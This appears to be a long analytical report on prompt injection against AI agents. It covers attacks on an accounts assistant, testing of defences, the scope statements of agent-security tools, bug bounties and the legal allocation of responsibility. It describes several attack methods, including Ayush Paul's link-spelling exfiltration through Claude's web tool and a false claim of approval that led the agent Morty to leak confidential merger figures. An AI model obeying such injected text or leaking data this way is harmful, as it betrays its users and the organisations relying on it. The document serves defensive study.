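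The jailbreak row has little to do with the accounts assistant's tools. Willison distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection, and worries that developers who confuse the two will ignore injection because they don't see embarrassing output as their problem. *Agentao* (2026), software for running agents under a policy, lists general jailbreak resistance as a non-goal. Its goals are to reduce the model's authority and to record what happens.

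### What the payment check is worth

The value of the payment check depends on what attackers try. Suppose the company receives 10,000 hostile emails, each with a 0.1% chance of steering the model. On average, ten will succeed. If six are Attack A, two are Attack B and two are Attack C, the payment check stops the six Attack A emails, and the other four do harm.

The attackers then notice that payments to unlisted accounts never arrive, and they switch to Attacks B and C. The same ten emails succeed, and the check stops none of them.

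The expected number of harmful emails is N × p × (1 − s), where N is the number of hostile emails, p is the chance that one steers the model, and s is the share of emails that steer it that the check can stop. A better model lowers p and a better check raises s. The table shows the effect of halving p.

| Situation | Emails that steer the model | Stopped by the payment check | Emails that do harm |
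|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix of attacks | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Attackers switch to B and C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Original mix, model twice as resistant | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Attackers switch, model twice as resistant | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Switching from Attack A to Attack B is harder than it looks from these numbers. A stranger gains nothing from Attack B, because the money goes to the listed supplier. To profit, the attacker has to be that supplier or work with it, and a known supplier is much easier to find and sue. The check is therefore useful even when it blocks no attacks, because it deters attackers who could profit only from Attack A.

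However, p may change. Attacks B and C can work through false claims instead of commands, and Zhang and colleagues found that a defence that removes injections was much weaker against claims. If p doubled after the switch, 20 emails would do harm.

The share of attacks blocked can also differ from the share of losses prevented. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each Attack A costs $900, each Attack B $800, and each Attack C a $5,000 claim. In the original mix, the ten emails would cost $17,000 without the check. The check stops 60% of them but saves only $5,400, or 32% of the loss. A company that looked only at the number of blocked attacks might put all its effort into payments and neglect the report.

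### Two opposite errors

Some injections succeed without any failure in the execution-control layer. When the manager receives a false report, the payment check has not failed, because it isn't meant to ensure that reports are accurate. Tightening it would block more legitimate payments without making the report more reliable. *LivePI* (2026) includes a defence that screens text before the model receives it, because a check on tool calls acts only after the model has read and reasoned over the prompt. The screening step doesn't decide which tools may run, but the policy on tool calls can use its warnings.

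An agent may also obey an injection without doing additional damage. In one of Dongol's examples, an assistant has permission to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an attacker's email makes it send the calendar, the attacker learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed. The assistant should not have obeyed the email, but by Dongol's standard it has leaked nothing new. It would leak something new if an injection made it include a password reset code in its reply.

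The opposite error is to treat execution control as a cure for injection. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page describes the limits of one such control, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data. The setting closes many of ChatGPT's sinks by limiting web browsing to stored copies of pages and turning off agent mode and the deep research tool. OpenAI expects this to reduce data theft substantially but does not guarantee to prevent it. It also warns that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer.

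Security papers often mention such limits in their lists of exclusions, which are easy to skip. Podala Narasimha leaves out the safety of text shown to humans. Dongol leaves out injections that make an agent act without leaking anything, which would include Attack A. The guarantee in *APEX* covers only operations that go through interfaces registered with it. These exclusions are reasonable for a research paper, but a company that adopts one of the systems has to cover the excluded threats another way.

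### Testing the model, the layer and the whole system

The company can catch both errors by testing each part separately. To test the model, the company can turn off the payment check, connect a fake payment tool that only records calls, and send hostile emails. An attack succeeds if the model writes the attacker's tool call or false sentence. The company should measure Attacks A, B and C separately, and include adaptive attacks.

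A test of several defences at once cannot show how much each contributes. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, discusses an evaluation in which Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models running in Claude Code's auto mode. None succeeded. But the success rate measured without auto mode's reviewer was only about 0.1%, and at that rate 720 independent attempts would all fail almost half the time, so the result is weak evidence of what the reviewer adds. Willison also doubts that auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run an innocent-looking download command before testing, and the download is malicious.

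To test the layer, the company can replace the model with a program that always does what the attacker wants. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) uses five levels of attacker. The weakest is naive, and the strongest is a fully compromised model that always obeys the attacker, tries every attack in a library, and floods the user with approval requests. The layer fails if it executes any action that the user's request does not authorise. A separate program checks for this independently of the defence.

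For the accounts assistant, the test program would request payments to unlisted accounts, payments of $1,000.01, and two simultaneous payments that together exceed the weekly limit. Since the payment check is ordinary code, the company should tolerate no failures. The tests should also include legitimate payments, because, as Dongol notes, a monitor that refuses everything is trivially secure.

A layer can also pass such tests with a badly designed rule. Willison describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. The security researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and used its text to persuade Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. The attack also obtained the user's home city and employer. Every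 step obeyed the rule, and Anthropic closed the gap by no longer allowing links from opened pages. *NOMOS* (2026) presents a way to find mistakes in rules earlier, by generating the rules from a written policy and checking them before they run. The check can find some defects, but people still have to think of attacks like Paul's.

Testing the whole system then shows whether the parts work together. GreyZone, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, has 46 attack scenarios in ten real agent applications. Each scenario specifies the starting state, the security policy, the attacker's goal and what the attacker may do. An independent program, called an oracle, checks the application's records to see whether the attack worked, so an agent's claim to have made a payment doesn't count as evidence. In one banking scenario, the attacker hides text in an invoice to get the assistant to pay them, and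 the oracle looks for new transactions.

GreyZone is mainly for comparing automated attack tools. Zhou and colleagues have published only two case studies so far, each a single run with a tool called Promptfoo. In the first, Promptfoo posed as a colleague and sent a coding agent ten messages asking for a secret key. The agent never revealed the key, but it ran a harmless diagnostic test, and Promptfoo used the result as a pretext for asking for the key again.

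The second attack succeeded. Promptfoo posed as an ordinary employee in a group chat and asked an assistant named Morty for figures from a confidential memo about a merger. A second agent, Meeseeks, held the memo, which was for management only. Morty refused at first, but in the fourth message Promptfoo claimed that the project lead had approved the request, and Morty accepted the claim. After the fifth message, Morty asked Meeseeks for the figures without mentioning who wanted them, saved them in a file in the group's workspace, and posted them in the chat.

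The answers to the three questions clearly place the main defence in the execution-control layer. The harm depended on Morty's request to Meeseeks, and refusing that request would have prevented it. Blocking only the chat message would have been too late, because the figures were also in the group's file. Software could also have recognised the violation if the request had carried the employee's identity, so the execution-control layer should attach that identity to every request. Training Morty to doubt claims of approval would be a useful backup.

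A failed attack is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues stress that it means only that the tool did not demonstrate that violation under the test conditions. The attack may never have reached the agent, the model may have ignored it, or the layer may have blocked the action. The company should therefore record where each test attack on the accounts assistant stopped. If the model ignored all the hostile emails, the payment check was never used, and only the test with a compromised model can show whether the check works.

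## Who is responsible for which failure

When a test shows where an attack got through, the company knows which part needs repair, but someone else may own that part. If Attack A succeeds because of a bug in the payment check, the maker of the check can fix it. If Attack C succeeds, the model provider, the maker of the execution-control layer and the company itself can each blame one of the others. Their security policies, lists of limitations and bug bounty rules show what each has agreed to take responsibility for.

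### What the makers of execution layers promise

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks agents' actions against policy. According to its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit governs tool calls, access to resources and messages between agents, but not what agents "think or say". It does not detect when an indirect injection has corrupted an agent's reasoning, when a call to a permitted tool contains false content, or when a series of permitted actions has a forbidden result. An agent allowed to read a database and post to Slack could therefore post the customer list there. Microsoft recommends filtering the model's output separately, with a tool such as Azure AI Content Safety.

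Microsoft's launch announcement, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, suggests broader protection than the toolkit's list of limitations does. It describes the toolkit as the first to address all ten agent risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software flaws. One of these risks is goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to achieve, and the announcement assigns it to a classifier that judges intent. The announcement and the list are consistent only if "address" means something weaker than "detect". The list is a better basis for a deployer's planning because it names specific gaps.

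*Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) pairs the toolkit with Microsoft's Agent Framework, which filters the model's input and output, and calls the combination "complete coverage". That claim is too strong for Attack C. A content filter screens for disallowed material, a prompt shield for injected commands, and the toolkit checks actions. A supplier's polite but false claim that a dispute is over may trigger none of them. Even a filter that compares the report with its source could pass the claim, because the source is the supplier's email.

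NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* requires that coding agents be unable to reach arbitrary network sites, write outside the project folder, or change their own configuration files. An agent should not be able to edit those configuration files even if the user approves. The guidance does not cover inaccurate or manipulated output, which NVIDIA treats as the user's responsibility.

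NVIDIA takes some decisions away from users to avoid approval fatigue, but it still leaves them to detect false summaries, which is often harder than recognizing dangerous commands. This division of responsibility makes more sense for code, which a developer can read and test, than for a report about a dispute that the manager reading it has not followed.

#### OpenClaw's line

OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, defines its responsibility by whether an attack crosses a security boundary. Its *Security Policy* states that the model is not a trusted principal and that attackers may manipulate it. An attack that consists only of prompt injection is out of scope unless it gets past a policy, authentication or sandbox boundary. An earlier version excluded prompt injection attacks without stating this exception, while the newer wording makes clear that a valid report can involve injection.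 OpenClaw's *Security trust model* applies the same test.

One advisory (a public notice of a security flaw) describes an injection that passes the test. OpenClaw's agent has a tool for changing some of the software's settings, and a list of protected settings was supposed to stop the model from changing the sensitive ones. But the list did not cover every setting added later. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an injected model could therefore change how commands run or where credentials go. The developers had promised that the model could not do this, so the gap was a vulnerability regardless of how the attacker manipulated the model.

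How much this promise protects an owner depends on the settings. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host computer without a sandbox and without requiring approval, so owners who want either protection must turn it on. The project describes both defaults as deliberate choices for an assistant with a single trusted owner. Under these defaults, an injected command that deletes the owner's files may cross no security boundary, and the project would probably close a report of it without action.

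The policy also treats the assistant's memory files as trusted. If an attacker gets a malicious note into one of them and the assistant later retrieves it, OpenClaw counts the retrieval as normal behaviour because it considers anyone who can edit those files to be a trusted operator already. This reasoning works for a person with access to the computer, but less well when a prompt injection makes the agent write the note itself, since the attacker then only has to send a message.

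### Which failures become advisories

OpenClaw's advisories show which failures its developers treat as ordinary software flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts all 470 advisories that researchers filed between January 31 and April 15, 2026, and compares them with the first 190, from February.

| Where the flaw was | First 190 | All 470 |
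|---|---|---|
| Gateway that connects the parts and checks who is calling | 40 | 121 |
| Links to messaging services | 35 | 119 |
| Rules for which shell commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Passing of requests to tools | 40 | 69 |
| Container that confines tools | 17 | 39 |
| Plug-ins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| Text that the model receives | 5 | 11 |
| Other | 0 | 6 |

The gateway and the messaging links account for just over half of the total. Many flaws in the links came from checking the wrong identity. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, each user has a permanent ID and a display name they can change. OpenClaw accepted either one when it compared a sender with the owner's list of permitted people. If the list contained "alice", any user could rename themselves Alice and give the agent orders. The developers fixed this by deleting the comparison with the display name.

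The rules for shell commands failed because they tried to recognise a command from its text. Suwansathit and colleagues describe several ways to write a forbidden command so that the check misses it, such as splitting it across lines or abbreviating an option. These are failures of the execution-control layer, and its maker can repair them without changing the model.

Only 2.3% of the advisories concern flaws in the text that the model receives. This figure reflects what the project accepts as a vulnerability, so it does not show that injection is rare. The project excludes attacks that consist only of injection, which gives researchers little reason to file them and the developers little reason to publish them.

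In one of the few that did qualify, OpenClaw put information about a Slack channel into the system prompt, the most trusted part of the model's input, although other people could edit that information. In another, it included headers from an error-logging service word for word. In both cases the software gave an outsider's text a place or a prominence it should not have had. Developers can correct that, but they have no comparable fix for a model's general tendency to treat its input as true, particularly in OpenClaw, where the people who run it choose their own model from several companies.

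A malicious skill called "yahoofinance" fell outside this system. Its instruction file claimed that the skill needed an extra program and told the reader to download and run it. OpenClaw loaded the file into the model's context, the agent passed the instructions on, and a user who followed them ran the attacker's code. The command rules didn't apply because the agent itself hadn't executed anything. OpenClaw tells owners to install only plug-ins they trust, which leaves the vetting to them, but this file looked like a normal list of requirements.

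### What AI companies pay researchers to find

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders who report flaws, so its rules show which failures a company wants to hear about and expects to fix. The one Google announced for its AI products on October 6, 2025 covers some prompt injections. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two indirect injections that qualify. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems are out of scope, which is misleading on its own.

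Google therefore judges an injection by its effect. The programme pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a major product and up to $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data. Bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Google wants people to report content problems through the products, where the report can include the model and the conversation.

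Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explained in 2024 why an earlier programme excluded jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who writes it. It is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. And a model may have infinitely many of them. The last two reasons also apply to text-domain injection, but the first does not. In Attack C, for example, the supplier writes the hostile text and the manager reads the result.

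Google also found AI flaws hard to reproduce. Its staff could not always tell whether a report was wrong or the attack worked only one time in a hundred. At that rate, a reviewer who made a hundred independent attempts would still have a 37% chance of never seeing the attack work.

OpenAI (2026) deals with this by setting a threshold. Its Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March, accepts problems that do not count as conventional security vulnerabilities. It covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information, if the attack works at least half the time. The email about a company restructuring that OpenAI described elsewhere worked in half of its tests, so it would just meet the threshold.

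The threshold spares reviewers a lot of work, but it doesn't measure how much harm an attack can do. A malicious email that succeeds one time in ten would not qualify, even if an attacker could send it to thousands of agents. As models become more resistant, more of the remaining attacks may fall below the threshold.

Jailbreaks are out of scope for OpenAI's programme too, although the company runs private contests for some of them. OpenAI may also reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm, case by case, if a specific step would fix them. A researcher could try to report Attack C under this rule, but would have difficulty naming such a step.

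Microsoft grades injections by their consequences in its severity classification for AI systems. An injection that steals another user's data or acts with that user's privileges is Critical if the victim does not have to do anything, and Important if the victim has to click. EchoLeak, in which Copilot leaked data through an image address, was Critical because it required no action from the victim. If the attacker can only influence the output, the injection is a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately under its principles for responsible AI.

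By contrast, the same table rates a flaw Critical if an attacker poisons the training data of a model that writes content for other users, even if the attack affects only what the model writes. A false sentence can therefore be a Critical flaw if it comes from poisoned training data, but not a security flaw at all if it comes from an email. A reasonable explanation is that a poisoned model affects everyone who uses it and the company can replace it, although a reader who acts on the false sentence suffers the same harm in both cases.

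In practice the division is less clear. In March 2026, an injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot's summaries received an entry in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) describes how hidden instructions in an email or file could alter a summary and lead a user to take a harmful step. But the entry classes the flaw as information disclosure, and its score of 7.1 reflects a high impact on confidentiality and a low one on integrity, so it isn't clear that the altered summary alone would have been enough for a CVE entry.

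Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that dealt with AI, 71% put prompt injection in scope, 45% harmful output, 27% jailbreaks and 17% hallucinations. The Google and OpenAI programmes came later but follow the same order of priority.

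### Whether a false report has an owner

Model providers accept that some injections will succeed, and OpenAI advises designers to limit the damage. Products that limit the damage mostly check actions, and their makers leave text to filters, the model or the user. Each party therefore leaves Attack C to another party that has not committed to handling it.

Providers still do some work against text-domain injection. They train their models to resist injected text whatever its purpose, and Google and Microsoft have separate processes for problems with content. But text-domain injection has no equivalent of Microsoft's commitment to fix severe breaches of Windows security boundaries. A researcher who finds a reliable way to falsify a summary can report it but usually can't expect a severity rating, a reward or a public advisory, and the harm falls on whoever relied on the summary.

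#### The case for narrow scopes

A security boundary is useful only if its maker can check whether someone has crossed it and repair the gap. If an agent sends a payment to an unlisted account, a developer can confirm the violation in the log and correct the code. Misleading summaries are harder to handle because careful readers may disagree about whether a summary is misleading, and more training cannot guarantee a fix. A company could not keep a promise to fix every misleading summary, and customers might take risks because of that promise.

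Narrow scopes also save time for the people who read reports. OpenClaw has no budget for bounties, and it asks for a working demonstration with every report because it receives so many findings generated by AI scanners. Its developers could receive many variations on "the model believed a false email", none of which they could fix in their own code. Time spent on these would delay fixes for flaws like the one with display names.

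#### The case against

The people who bear the remaining harm are often the least able to detect it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* describes a Microsoft scenario in which a finance analyst receives a link to what looks like a trusted news site. The end of the web address contains hidden instructions, which enter the assistant's prompt when the analyst asks for a summary. Nothing on the screen looks unusual. The analyst could have read the article instead of asking for a summary, but it is hard to say what else they should have done differently.

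Excluding a type of failure also affects what researchers can learn about it. They can use OpenClaw's advisories to count and compare flaws in its gateway, but there is no similar record of falsified reports. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 1,130 entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that the policies concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents concerned content safety. The failures people report in public are therefore not mainly the ones that vendors offer to fix. This doesn't show that text-domain injection is common, because the database also includes discrimination and ordinary errors.

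A broad exclusion can also hide repairable flaws. Under OpenClaw's earlier wording, a reader could have mistaken the Slack flaw for an excluded prompt injection attack, even though the developers could fix it in their own code.

The argument for narrow scopes is convincing for bug bounties, which need a clear criterion for success. It doesn't justify leaving text out of every commitment, because some promises about text are easy to verify. A maker can promise that the display will list every outside document that entered the prompt, that a saved note will keep its source label, or that no summary will load an image from an unapproved site. A developer can use a log to confirm that any of these promises has failed, then fix the problem. Keeping these promises doesn't make the report true, but it gives the reader a better chance of noticing if the report is false.

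### Shared responsibility and the law

Cloud computing companies answered a similar question with shared-responsibility models. Amazon Web Services, for example, secures its buildings, hardware and underlying software, while customers secure their own data, accounts and settings. Customers have less to secure when Amazon runs more of the system for them.

Microsoft recommends a similar four-layer division for agents. Filters on the model's input and output catch harmful content, the toolkit catches unauthorised actions, the deployer's application catches errors specific to the business, and containers and network rules catch attempts to escape. Under this scheme, Attack B belongs to the application layer, because only the company can say what counts as proof of delivery.

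Responsibility is harder to assign for Attack C than for most cloud failures, because the false sentence passes through all four layers and each may work exactly as its maker intended. In the cloud, a stolen customer password and a faulty server are failures in different places, so it is usually clear who must act.

Deployers also decide who can give an agent instructions. OpenClaw warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority, and that people who do not trust each other need separate installations. A company that lets all its staff use one assistant with access to management files has given them all that access, whether or not it realised it. OpenClaw does not promise to isolate the users of a shared installation from each other, whatever its settings.

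The law assigns some duties, though mostly for particular uses of AI. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Because the article includes outputs, it covers false text as well as forbidden actions. This duty falls on the company that puts the system on the market, which may not be the one that trained the model. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it.

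Software that screens job applicants is generally high-risk under the Act, so its seller will have to deal with a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Software that pays suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses, so these duties would not cover the accounts assistant. The duties are not yet in force. Microsoft gave August 2026 as the starting date when it launched its toolkit, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

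Buying an execution-control layer does not transfer these duties to its maker. Siddique includes a disclaimer that Microsoft's toolkit does not guarantee compliance with the AI Act or any other regulation, and advises readers to consult a lawyer.

Courts can also hold a deployer responsible for what its assistant tells the public. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved no attacker, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. Still, a company would have trouble arguing that a customer should have known not to believe its assistant.

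That reasoning helps a deceived outsider more than it helps the deploying company in Attack C, where the deceived reader is its own manager. The company could sue the supplier for deception if it can prove who wrote the hidden text. Its claims against the model provider or the maker of the layer would depend on its contracts with them, and the published scope statements suggest these claims would be weak.

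### Dividing the duties

A sensible rule is to give each duty to the party that can detect the failure and correct it. Responsibility for actions would then usually fall where existing scope statements put it, but providers and makers would have more responsibility for defaults and text.

If a deployer installs Microsoft's toolkit but forgets to load any policies, the toolkit allows every action, and Microsoft warns that the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". The deployer made the mistake, but only Microsoft can change the default for everyone. A toolkit that refused every action until it had a policy would reveal the mistake within minutes. Microsoft offers such a strict mode, recommends it for real use, and is working on a warning at start-up. Microsoft should answer for the misleading dashboard, and the deployer for the missing policies.

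The deployer also has to manage what the layer does not track. For instance, the toolkit does not withdraw an email credential when an agent moves to a task that doesn't need it, so an attacker who takes over the agent during the second task can still send mail. Microsoft suggests using credentials that expire quickly, but the deployer has to set them up.

For Attack C, the provider should measure how often outside text distorts a report separately from how often it triggers an action, because a deployer cannot judge the risk from the second figure alone. The maker of the software that displays the report should show where the report's statements came from. The deployer should maintain the dispute file and decide which decisions need an original document. It is then reasonable to expect the manager to look at that document before dropping a claim, but not to detect a hidden instruction in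 an email the assistant read.

| Party | Duties | Failure it should answer for | What it cannot promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train the model to resist injection; publish success rates for harmful actions and for false text; accept reports of both | A model that is much easier to mislead than the published tests suggest | That no injection will succeed |
| Maker of the execution-control layer | Apply the deployer's rules to every action; refuse actions when no rules are loaded; fix ways around the check; preserve and show source labels; list what the layer does not cover | A payment to an unlisted account despite a correct rule | That permitted actions are wise, or that text is true |
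| Deployer | Write the rules; grant few permissions and short-lived credentials; protect the approved list; decide who may instruct the agent; keep independent records of deliveries and disputes | A false bill paid with no delivery check or spending limit; a claim dropped because no procedure required the original agreement | That the model or the layer has no flaws |
| User | Avoid pasting in strangers' instructions; read the few approval requests that matter; check the original document when the procedure requires it; report suspicious results | Approving a payment when the request clearly shows that something is wrong | To notice manipulation that the display does not reveal |
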